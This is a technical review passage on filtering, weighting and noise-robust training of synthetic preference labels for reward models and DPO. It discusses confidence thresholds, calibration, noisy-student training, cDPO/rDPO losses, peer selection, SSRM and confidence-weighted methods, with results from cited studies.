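The alternative is to keep the N% of pairs with the highest confidence, whatever the confidence values are. With N at 60, this rule selects the same 6,000 pairs before and after recalibration. The selection stays the same under any adjustment that preserves the order of the pairs, including temperature scaling and the inflated margins that self-training produces. In the bell-curve example, the top 33% are the same pairs at every value of β, and 98% of their labels are correct. A cutoff at the average confidence, as in FreeMatch, also keeps the same 6,000 pairs in the recalibration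 example, because the average falls from 0.78 to 0.66. In other cases it may not keep the same pairs.

This protection matters because self-trained models' confidence is often wrong. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) reports that leading pseudo-labeling methods for images are significantly miscalibrated. Sohn and colleagues themselves suggest improving FixMatch's calibration.

A top-N% rule has the opposite weakness, because it keeps N% of the pairs however poor their labels are. If a batch contained only close pairs, a top-60% rule would keep 60% of them, and 60% of the kept labels would be correct, while a confidence cutoff of 0.8 would reject every pair. The developer can guard against this by having people label a small sample of the pairs the rule keeps.

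Neither rule separates the misled pairs from the clear ones, but calibrating within groups can. If the developer suspects the feature and measures accuracy only on confident pairs that have it, a confidence of 0.9 is recalibrated to 0.3. Ties aside, a probability of 0.3 for one response means 0.7 for the other, so the developer should reverse these labels. A threshold of 0.8 then drops the reversed pairs, which are at 0.7, and keeps only the clear ones, with an error rate of 10%. A hundred human labels from the group would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within about nine points.

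Real groups rarely separate wrong labels from correct ones this cleanly. Suppose the feature is length, and the developer groups together all pairs in which the labeler confidently picked the longer response. If half of the clear pairs also fall into this group, the group's accuracy is 60%. The threshold discards 2,400 correct labels along with 1,600 wrong ones, leaving only 2,000 pairs. The developer also has to suspect the feature before they can define a group and measure its accuracy.

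### Evidence beyond confidence

A filter can also use evidence that the confidence figure leaves out. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, blame the weak results of ordinary pseudo-labeling on poor calibration, which lets wrong labels through with high confidence. To find these labels, they run the network ten times on each image, each time with a different random set of its units switched off (a technique called dropout). The standard deviation of the ten probabilities serves as a measure of uncertainty, u. They keep a label with probability p only if

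p ≥ 0.7 and u ≤ 0.05

On every dataset they examined, the calibration error of the selected labels fell as they selected for lower uncertainty.

They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, the test error was 22.60% with no selection and 16.50% with selection by confidence alone. Using dropout to calibrate the confidence lowered the error to 13.68%. The full method, which also selects by uncertainty, lowered it further to 8.14%, a reduction about twice as large as the one from calibration.

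In the first round, selecting labels by confidence raised their accuracy from 72.03% to 77.44%, while the full method kept 20,217 labels, about 41% of the total, with an accuracy of 94.87%. Part of this advantage may come from stricter selection, since Rizve and colleagues did not compare retained sets of equal size. After ten rounds, though, the full method kept 93% of the labels, and 90% of those were correct.

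A small part of the improvement would not carry over to preference data. The method also trains on negative labels, such as "not a truck", when it can't assign a class, but ruling out one response in a preference pair is the same as choosing the other. Without negative labels, the error was 9.46%.

This kind of uncertainty shows where versions of the same network disagree. It should catch many confident guesses about unfamiliar pairs, but it may miss a misleading feature that the whole network has learned to rely on, because all ten runs would make the same mistake.

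*SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate small network that takes an example and a proposed label and predicts how close that label is to the true one. The network learns from human-labeled data at first, and later also from pseudo-labels it has selected. By the end of training, the labels it kept were 3.1% to 3.5% more accurate than FlexMatch's. On STL-10, it also kept more of them, between 90% and 95%, while FlexMatch and FreeMatch stayed below 90%. Better evidence can therefore improve both the accuracy and the number of labels kept, which moving a threshold cannot do.

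The judging network still depends partly on the labeler, because its input is the labeler's internal representation of each example. It can learn to discount a misleading feature only if the human-labeled data contain cases where that feature predicts the wrong label.

### Easy pairs and near ties

Even when every retained label is correct, the retained pairs are not a representative sample of all pairs. Wang and colleagues show that a threshold excludes more examples as the two classes become more alike, so a threshold on preference pairs favors easy comparisons.

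A confidence threshold can strongly favor easy pairs, as the bell-curve example shows. Suppose half of all pairs are easy, with the curves centered on 1 and −1 as before, and half are hard, with the curves centered on 0.5 and −0.5. The labeler is right on 84% of the easy pairs and 69% of the hard ones, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated on both. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 67% of the easy pairs and 22% of the hard ones, so easy pairs make up three quarters of the retained set. A threshold of 0.95 keeps 33% of the easy pairs and 0.8% of the hard ones, so easy pairs make up 98% of the retained set.

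*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the usual justification for thresholds as heuristic, since they work in practice but lack a firm theoretical basis. It derives an exact formula for the bias a threshold introduces when a developer runs a regression on the retained labels.

The excluded examples may be the ones a model most needs. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the images FixMatch was rejecting halfway through training on CIFAR-100. For each image, they divided the distance to the center of its true class by the distance to the nearest other class, both measured in the network's internal representation. A ratio of 1 means the image is about midway between two classes. The median was 0.985 for rejected images and 0.425 for accepted ones.

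Jiang and colleagues keep the threshold and add a small network that works only on the rejected images. It produces a corrected soft label for each image and estimates how useful that label would be, and the most useful ones go back into training. Many of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between training runs, but error fell in all 30 combinations of method and dataset they tried, by 1.49 percentage points on average.

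Rejected images need corrected labels to be useful for training. Jiang and colleagues found that returning these images to training with their original labels produced a higher error than leaving them out. Lowering FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on images near a class boundary only from 33.28% to 34.15%, while correcting the labels raised it to 46.08%. Rejecting a label may thus be correct even when the example itself is valuable.

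The added network learns which corrections help by testing them against human labels and the model's most confident pseudo-labels. If a misleading feature has corrupted those pseudo-labels, it can corrupt the corrections too.

Near ties between responses differ from images near a class boundary because even an ambiguous image, such as a blurred photograph of a cat, has a correct label. When two responses are equally good, the best target is a probability of 0.5. Training on that target pulls the reward margin toward zero, so the model puts less weight on whatever distinguishes the two responses.

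Suppose one answer is twice as long as the other and no better. A soft label of 0.5 would reduce any credit the reward model gives to length. Hard labels on many such pairs would have a similar effect if the verdicts split evenly between long and short answers. A threshold removes these pairs and keeps ones like the South African pair, in which the better answer is also the longer one, so the model has less data to teach it that length and quality are different. Near ties can teach this only if the labeler recognizes them. A labeler that favors length will confidently pick the longer answer, and the pair will pass the threshold with a label that rewards length.

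## Noise injection and training on noisy preference labels

A confidence threshold only determines which labels a model trains on. Developers can also change how the model trains on them, often by adding noise. Student noise randomly disturbs the model's inputs or weights while it trains on pseudo-labels. Label smoothing makes the training targets less certain, and randomly flipping a fixed share of the labels has the same effect on average. Mixup, which blends examples along with their labels, combines student noise with label smoothing. Label noise, by contrast, means wrong labels that are already in the data.

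### Noise for the student, none for the labeler

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, made student noise the center of their method. They trained a teacher, which acts as the labeler, on ImageNet's labeled photographs. From a collection of 300 million photographs, they discarded those on which a small network's confidence was 0.3 or less, and evened out the number of images per class. The teacher labeled the resulting set. A student network at least as large as the teacher then trained on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together. They added noise during this training by distorting the student's images, switching off random units (dropout) and skipping random layers. The student then became the next teacher. After three rounds, accuracy on ImageNet reached 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the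 extra images.

To test the effect of the noise, they ran a single round with a smaller network as both teacher and student, and removed the noise only from the pseudo-labeled images.

| Training | 1.3 million extra images | 130 million extra images |
|---|---|---|
| No pseudo-labels | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noise in the student only | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Same, without image distortion | 83.6% | 84.6% |
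| No noise in student or teacher | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise in student and teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without noise, the student barely improved on its teacher, and with the smaller set it did slightly worse. A soft label has no effect once the student's probability equals the teacher's, and noise keeps the two probabilities different. If the teacher assigns a pair a probability of 0.9 and the student assigns a noisy version of it 0.7, a training step adds 0.2 times the learning rate to the margin. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's label even when the input is noisy.

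The teacher labels data without noise because any mistake that noise causes would become a training target. A network with dropout switched off also behaves like an average of many smaller networks, so the student has to match a stronger model than itself. Adding noise to the teacher lowered performance by 0.2 points with the smaller set and 0.7 with the larger one.

He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, found much the same in translation. They trained a model on 100,000 English–German sentence pairs and had it translate 3.8 million more English sentences. They then trained it on its own translations, and then on the human ones again. The results below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

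| Noise while training on the model's own translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No self-training | 15.6 |
| No noise | 16.3 |
| Dropout | 17.5 |
| Dropped, masked and shuffled input words | 17.9 |
| Dropout and disturbed input words | 19.3 |

The small gain without noise came partly from beam search, which looks for a high-probability translation instead of drawing one at random. With randomly drawn translations and no dropout, the model scored 15.5 after training on its own output, which was no improvement, as expected without noise.

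He, Gu and colleagues think that noise helps by making a model treat similar inputs alike. They tested this on a toy task, adding two whole numbers below 100, with 250 labeled examples. Ordinary self-training cut the average error from 7.6 to 6.2, and self-training with noise, added by randomly swapping the two numbers, cut it to 4.5. Wrong answers surrounded by good ones tended to improve, but some good answers surrounded by wrong ones got worse, so this smoothing can spread errors as well as correct them.

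The amount of noise matters, and He, Gu and colleagues knew no way to choose it except by trying several values. The effect of a confidence filter depended on how they combined the model's translations with the human ones. In three rounds of training with noise, a model trained first on its own translations and then on the human ones scored 21.8 using all of its translations and 21.6 starting with the most confident ones. When they mixed the two, the filter raised the score from 18.8 to 20.0.

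Developers can add only some kinds of noise to preference pairs, because shuffling the words of a response would change its quality. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) therefore rephrase only the prompt, by translating it into Chinese and back. This leaves the length of both responses unchanged, so this kind of student noise is unlikely to remove a length bias.

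### What wrong labels do to the reward margin

Suppose many similar pairs are labeled, and a share q of the labels favor response A. Qu and colleagues show that the margin with the lowest DPO loss is then

best margin = ln(q / (1 − q))

If A is always truly better and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, q is 0.8 and the best margin is ln 4, or 1.39. The model still ranks A first, but with a confidence of 0.8, whereas clean labels would push it toward 1. At a flip rate of 40%, the margin shrinks to 0.41. The order reverses only if more than half the labels are wrong.

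Random label flips can still cause a confidence threshold to reject correct labels. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, a reward model that fits the noisy label distribution perfectly never has a confidence above 0.8. If that model is then used as a labeler, a cutoff of 0.95 rejects every pair, even though all of its labels are correct.

Systematic errors do reverse the order. Suppose the worse response in one subgroup is longer, and its length misleads the labeler on 70% of the pairs. Then q is 0.3, the best margin is ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85, and the model picks the worse response with a confidence of 0.7. More data from the same labeler makes the fitted margin more precise but doesn't correct its sign. With 100 labels, chance would leave it between about −1.3 and −0.4, and with 10,000, between about −0.89 and −0.80.

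This assumes that the model can distinguish the subgroup from other pairs. If it can't, it learns a compromise between them, which may be right or wrong for the subgroup.

### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Two changes to the DPO loss take a flip rate ε as an input. Let h be the policy's reward margin in favor of the labeled winner. The label-smoothed loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO), is

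cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h)

This is the average DPO loss if the developer flips each label with probability ε. It treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, and it stops raising the margin once the model's confidence reaches 1 − ε. It does not undo flips already in the data. If 20% of the labels are wrong and ε is 0.2, the effective share of labels favoring A falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the best margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75.

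Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the smoothing term and rescale the result:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

This robust DPO (rDPO) loss, averaged over random label flips at rate ε, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the true labels. The proof requires that the flips be unrelated to the content of the pair and that ε be known and below one half.

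The losses differ in how strongly they push the policy toward a label. At a margin of 2 and an ε of 0.2, the weight on the update is 0.12 for DPO, −0.08 for cDPO and 0.45 for rDPO. The negative weight means that cDPO is now reducing the margin. rDPO pushes harder than DPO toward every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber them. This takes more data, and Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

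In practice nobody knows the flip rate ε. It affects the best margin by changing the effective share of labels for A, which is q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε with cDPO and (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) with rDPO.

| Loss and assumed flip rate | Best margin, 20% wrong at random | Best margin, subgroup with 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| cDPO, 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.66 |
| cDPO, 0.2 | 0.75 | −0.49 |
| cDPO, 0.3 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
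| rDPO, 0.1 | 1.95 | −1.10 |
| rDPO, 0.2 | grows without limit | −1.61 |
| rDPO, 0.3 | grows without limit | falls without limit |

With cDPO, misjudging the flip rate changes the trained model's confidence but not which response it prefers, as long as the assumed rate is below 0.5. With rDPO, assuming too low a rate corrects only part of the effect of the flipped labels, and assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident about closer pairs. For example, when 20% of the labels are flipped and response A is always better, the correct rate of 0.2 lets the margin grow without limit, as it should. If careful readers would favor A only 70% of the time, an assumed rate of 0.3 leads to a confidence of 0.8 in A instead of 0.7.

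In the misleading subgroup, rDPO nearly doubles the margin in favor of the worse response, even when the assumed flip rate is right for the rest of the data. This happens because rDPO treats the minority of correct labels as the flipped ones. cDPO shrinks the margin, but the model still favors the worse response.

A single flip rate can't describe both groups. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead let the probability of a flip depend on features of the pair, and other variants of rDPO use the labeler's confidence. If length is among the features, such a model could learn that labels on long responses are less reliable. It would still need some basis for distinguishing label errors from a real preference for long responses.

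The rDPO correction works on average over many similar pairs, which creates a further difficulty when each pair has only one label. A model flexible enough to memorize individual labels can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin on each pair, whether or not the label is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their guarantee by assuming that margins are bounded.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model first. The final policy then scored 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the smoothed one and 0.94 with the robust one.

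On real dialogue data, where the noise rate was unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO raised the win rate by 51.2% over the starting model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The comparison favors rDPO a little, because they chose the rate by rDPO's accuracy on test data and then used the same rate for cDPO.

### How much label noise costs

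Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage over a wide range of error rates. Earlier work that they collected put the error rates of AI labelers and reward models at anywhere from 15% to more than 40%. They trained policies with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and to answer users. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward, and they corrupted its verdicts in three ways:

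- random noise flipped every label with the same probability;
- stochastic noise drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probability, so that close pairs flipped most often;
- Gaussian noise added an independent random error to the score of each response.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%, when the labels carried no information. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not offset the noise, and more dropout made the results considerably worse, so student noise does not always compensate for wrong labels.

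All three kinds of noise did about equal harm at the same error rate. That finding does not extend to systematic errors, because none of the three depends on a feature of the response such as length. Even the Gaussian errors, which Gao and colleagues use to imitate an inaccurate reward model, are independent across responses.

They also tested confidence thresholds. A cutoff of 0.8 improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, although it removed more than half of the pairs. It did not help with random flips, because clear pairs were as likely to be flipped as close ones. These results are a best case for filtering, because the confidence scores came from the gold reward model, which no developer has, and therefore identified exactly which pairs were close.

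Newer tests give mixed results on how much a corrected loss helps. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped, and had GPT-5.1 compare each result with ordinary DPO. At every noise rate on both tasks, cDPO lost more comparisons than it won, and rDPO won more than it lost. For reward models, an experiment with peer selection gave results less favorable to rDPO.

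### Treating disagreement as noise

A developer who can't estimate the flip rate might try to find the flipped pairs by looking for labels with high loss. The loss is high when the model gives the label a low probability, which tends to happen with wrong labels because they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked the loss on each preference pair while training a reward model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Most pairs had a low, stable loss. Others had a loss that stayed high or fluctuated, and the fluctuating pairs included some that people also found hard to judge. A reward model trained only on a low-loss half of the data produced a better policy than one trained on all of it.

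One approach trains two reward models side by side, because a model that filters by its own loss could suffer from confirmation bias. From every batch, each model picks the pairs on which it agrees most strongly with the label, and the other model trains on them. Each picks a share of the batch equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. Training also moves from easy pairs to hard ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

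The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over several training and test sets. *ROPO* (2024) is another method designed for noisy preferences.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.4% | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
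| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| Peer selection | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO and label smoothing both did slightly worse than the ordinary loss, while peer selection gained almost five points.

Qu and colleagues weight preference pairs instead of dropping them. A small network sets each pair's weight from the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. It learns weights that keep the policy's verdicts the same when the prompt is rephrased, using only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.6 as targets. On summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, correctly labeled pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones, and the method did about as well as rDPO. All the flips were random. Because the targets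 are the policy's own verdicts, training can reinforce a wrong verdict if it stays the same when the prompt is rephrased.

### When dropping disagreement is confirmation bias

Removing the labels that a model disagrees with works if the model is right more often than the labels on the type of pair being filtered. Suppose a dataset has 8,000 ordinary pairs, where 20% of the labels are wrong at random, and 2,000 pairs with a misleading feature, where 70% are wrong. A model fits both groups, reaching a margin of 1.39 on the ordinary pairs and −0.85 on the misleading ones, and the developer then drops every label that the model disagrees with.

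| Group | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 1,600 of 8,000 | 0 of 6,400 |
| Pairs with the misleading feature | 1,400 of 2,000 | 1,400 of 1,400 |
| All pairs | 30% | 18% |

In the second group the correct labels have high loss, so the filter deletes all 600 of them. The overall error rate still falls, so a developer who looks only at the average would think the cleaning had worked. Checking the labels directly is also hard. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, notes that preference data has no ground truth for which labels are correct, so it judges each method by the model trained on the cleaned data.

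Zhang, Jing and colleagues' best evidence against this worry comes from the runs without added flips, where any errors were already in the human labels. When they trained on Anthropic's dialogues, peer selection raised accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, from 66.5% to 77.6%. A filter that mostly reinforced the models' own mistakes should not have improved accuracy on an outside test by that much. In another experiment on the same dialogues, peer selection also clearly beat having a model filter its own data.

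Both results show that peer selection helps on average, but they don't rule out worse results for a subgroup. The researchers also flipped labels at random, which is the case where dropping disagreement should work. Because the two models learn from the same labels, both may learn to favor length if the labels do, and then fail to filter out each other's mistakes.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how much a single label can reveal. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and the true reward margin d is known. Even the best possible test of whether the label was flipped then errs with probability

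1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a label favors the lower-scored response is 12% at a reward margin of 2 and 50% for a tie. A label that contradicts an accurate reward model may therefore reflect a reasonable minority opinion rather than an error.

Their own method gives each label a weight from 1 (trust it) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). The weight stays at 1 when the model agrees with the label and drops only when the model clearly disagrees. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the resulting policy's win rate did not fall as the noise increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

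The method has to start from an ordinary DPO fit. Reversing every label and every weight would explain the data equally well, so only the starting point determines which of the two solutions the method finds. Luo and colleagues prove that it recovers the true preferences if the first fit points in the right direction. In a subgroup where 70% of the labels are wrong, the first fit points the wrong way, and the method could reverse the correct labels.

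When a model labels its own data, its initial predictions match all of the labels, so its loss on each one is the negative logarithm of its confidence. Dropping pairs with a loss above about 0.22 is then the same as applying a confidence threshold of 0.8, and the loss adds no information beyond the model's confidence.

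## Filtering and weighting synthetic preference pairs by confidence

Robotics researchers filtered preference pairs by confidence before language-model developers did. In *SURF* (2022), Park and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of simulated robots, used it to label more pairs of clips, and kept only the labels with confidence above a cutoff. Yifei He and colleagues applied the same idea to text with Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM). Later methods weighted pairs by confidence instead of using a cutoff, or labeled responses one at a time instead of in pairs.

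### Self-training behind a threshold

SSRM starts from a small set of labeled pairs and a large set of unlabeled ones:

1. Show the model a prompt with both responses, in random order, and train it on the labeled pairs to answer "A" or "B".
2. Have the model judge every unlabeled pair. The probability of the letter it picks is its confidence.
3. Keep the verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 as hard labels, and add them to the originally labeled pairs.
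4. Go back to the language model as it was before step 1, and train it once through the combined set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model as the labeler.

The published pseudocode continues training from the latest model, but in their experiments, He and colleagues restarted training each round because several passes over preference data tend to cause overfitting. Wrong labels still carry over, since each new model is trained on the previous model's labels.

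He et al. drew about 700,000 pairs from eight open datasets. They gave Llama3-8B the labels for a sixteenth of these pairs and Gemma-2B the labels for a quarter. They also took PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that could already compare responses, and trained it on a different dataset using only its own labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on one of its four categories, Chat Hard, which tends to favor simpler answers.

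| Model and measure | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, average | 68.83% | 84.19% | 86.21% |
| Llama3-8B, Chat Hard | 40.79% | 59.21% | 65.35% |
| Gemma-2B, average | 52.44% | 62.54% | 65.76% |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 35.96% | 35.65% | 37.50% |
| PairRM, average | 58.03% | 70.12% | not tested |
| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.29% | 42.98% | not tested |

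Self-training closed 88% of the gap to full labeling for Llama and 76% for Gemma. Llama trained on a quarter of the original labels, without self-training, reached 83.72%, so three rounds of pseudo-labels helped about as much as 131,000 additional labels. The gain also depends on labels being scarce. He and colleagues started Llama on a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter would have left little room for improvement.

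Pseudo-labels made up 54% of Llama's training set in the first round, 85% in the second and 88% in the third. The share of unlabeled pairs retained grew from 8% to 38% and then 47%, although the confidence cutoff stayed at 0.8. Either better judgment or inflated confidence would produce this growth.

He and colleagues checked calibration by plotting confidence against accuracy, though only for Gemma. After the first stage, Gemma was underconfident, with confidence close to 0.5 on many pairs. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy much better, especially at the high end. However, training on hard labels tends to raise confidence, which helps an underconfident model but could make an overconfident labeler's calibration worse.

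The averages also hide large differences between categories. PairRM's accuracy on Safety rose from 39.80% to 88.91%, which accounts for the entire rise in its average. Its mean accuracy on the other three categories fell from 64.1% to 63.9%, including a ten-point drop on Chat Hard. He and colleagues suggest that the unlabeled data filled a gap in PairRM's safety training. But PairRM supplied every label itself, so the data contained no new judgments about what is safe. Training may instead have changed which general features the model relied on, in a way that happened to help on Safety and hurt on Chat Hard.

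He and colleagues attribute the trouble with Chat Hard to a conflict over length, since the ordinary Chat category tends to favor longer answers. Gemma's errors on Chat Hard look systematic. It was wrong nearly two times out of three, and training on pseudo-labels or on the full set of original labels made little difference. Llama's accuracy on Chat Hard rose from below 50% to above 50% after self-training, so a larger model can sometimes correct such an error by training on its own confident labels.

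He and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.8, so none of this isolates the threshold's effect. They argue that a model trained on all of its pseudo-labels would end up no better than the labeler, but they did not test this. The amount of training also differed, since Llama trained on about 352,000 pairs in its last round, eight times as many as in the first stage. For the sky-image classifiers, a similar gain disappeared when the comparison model received the same number of extra updates.

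He and colleagues tested whether the improved labeler produced a better policy. They had Gemma label the same pairs before and after self-training, and trained a separate Gemma-2B policy on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 then graded the policies out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The score was 1.41 without preference training, 1.76 with the labels from before self-training and 2.29 with the labels from after it. This is the expected order, but all three scores are so low that the result may not carry over to capable policies.

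### Weighting the labels of a small model

The labeler can also be a much smaller model than the policy. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used some human-labeled pairs to train models as small as OPT-125M (125 million parameters). They used the small model to label the remaining pairs, then trained a larger policy on those labels with DPO. The policy sometimes matched or beat one trained on human labels.

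Tao and Li treated all of the small model's labels as equally reliable. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept this setup but multiplied the loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = 2 · confidence − 1

The method is called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). A tie gets a weight of 0, a pair with confidence 0.6 gets 0.2, and the South African pair, with confidence 0.88, gets 0.76. If the labeler is calibrated, the weight is the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong.

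Weighting a hard label by 2c − 1, where c is the label's confidence, resembles using a soft label only at the start of training. Let z be the policy's margin in favor of the labeled winner. A soft label pushes the margin up in proportion to c − σ(z), and a weighted hard label in proportion to (2c − 1)(1 − σ(z)). DPO starts with z at 0, where both expressions equal c − 0.5. For a pair with c = 0.6, the push from the soft label falls to zero once σ(z) reaches 0.6, while the push from the weighted label is still 0.08. The weight therefore slows training on a near tie but does not stop the margin from growing past the level that matches the label's confidence.

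The weight also doesn't protect against confident errors. In the constructed set of 10,000 pairs with a misleading feature, CW-PO would lower the error rate from 34% to 31%, but the share of errors caused by the misleading feature would rise from 41% to 64%.

Afzali and colleagues made their labelers more accurate than Tao and Li's by training them as ordinary reward models. Tao and Li's labelers choose the preferred response using a DPO model's implicit reward. On the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data, the ordinary reward models matched 63% to 69% of the human labels, while labelers trained in Tao and Li's way matched 52% to 57%.

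Afzali and colleagues tested whether confidence identified the better labels by training policies on only the most confident pairs. The labelers were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the policies were larger models from the same families. The figures below show how often a separate reward model, used as the gold reward, scored the trained policy's response above that of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data and the two combined.

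| Labels used for training | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Labeler, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Labeler, top 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Labeler, top 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Labeler, top 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Labeler, all pairs weighted | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Dropping the least confident 70% of the pairs raised the win rate by three points for OPT and six for Qwen. This is the most direct evidence for filtering among the results on text, because the labeler stayed the same and only the selection of pairs changed.

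Weighting pairs by confidence produced higher win rates than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%, on all three datasets and for both policies. For Qwen on the combined data, the win rate was 75.2% with weighting and 71.3% with the top 30%. The advantage over the better filter ranged from 0.6 to 10.6 percentage points and was largest for Qwen on the helpfulness data. Without that case, the average advantage falls from 3.5 points to 2.0.

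Two differences between the methods could explain the advantage. Weighting emphasizes the surest pairs more, but it also keeps every pair, so over the same five epochs the policy gets more than three times as many updates as with the top 30%. Afzali and colleagues did not compare the two at an equal number of updates, but they did try other weights for Qwen. Using the confidence itself as the weight, which gives a tie half the influence of a pair labeled with full confidence, produced an average of 69.4% instead of 72.7%. Giving ties almost no weight therefore seems to matter, though each figure comes from a single training run.

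Afzali and colleagues describe the weight as well calibrated, but they never compare confidence with accuracy. Their appendix contains only histograms of the weights, which look similar on most of the datasets and clearly different on UltraFeedback. The top 30% worked best, which suggests that the labelers tend to be more confident when they are correct, but not that their confidence is calibrated, as it must be for the weight to have its intended meaning.

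### How a policy can do better without human labels

It may seem odd that labels which agree with people only 65% of the time could train a better policy than the human labels themselves. One explanation is that people make random mistakes and a model trained on many of their labels averages these out. Suppose human labels are right with probability h, the labeler is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Then

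agreement = a · h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If a labeler agrees with human annotators 65% of the time and the annotators are right 75% of the time, the labeler must be right 80% of the time. If the annotators are right 90% of the time, the labeler is right only 69% of the time. The two are equally accurate at about 77%, so a labeler with 65% agreement is more accurate than its annotators only if more than about 23% of their labels are wrong.

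Afzali and colleagues do not measure the human error rate, but some of their results fit this explanation. Increasing the labeler from 0.5 billion parameters to 7 billion raised its average agreement with people across three datasets only from 62.5% to 65.7%. They attribute this to the simplicity of choosing between two responses, but noise in the human labels would also limit agreement. They also print several pairs on which the labeler confidently disagreed with the annotator. In one, a user asks what to do about red ant stings. The annotator preferred a response that mostly warned about creams and skin conditions, while the labeler preferred, with 98% confidence, one that recommended a cold compress.

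Selection is a second possible explanation. A filter removes many near ties, on which human labels are probably least reliable. The policy trained on human labels had to learn from all of those pairs, unlike the policy trained on the top 30%. A policy trained on human labels for the same 30% might have done just as well, but Afzali and colleagues did not test this.

The comparison may also favor the labeler, because the labeler and the gold reward are both reward models and may reward the same superficial features. In one example from Afzali and colleagues, CW-PO summarized a Reddit post about broken trust in about 60 words, roughly the length of the post without its title. The fine-tuned model without preference training used about 40. Neither of the paper's main measures corrects for length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted method still scored higher, by an average of 2.2 to 5.7 points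 depending on the combination of models and training loss, but language models used as judges often favor longer answers too.

The success of Tao and Li's labels in these experiments is a further reason for caution. On the combined dialogue data, the Qwen labeler trained with their method agreed with people 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Yet the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on its labels had a win rate of 72.0%, compared with 71.1% with human labels. Gao and colleagues had found that training brings much smaller gains as the error rate nears 50%, so something other than label accuracy must contribute to the win rate.

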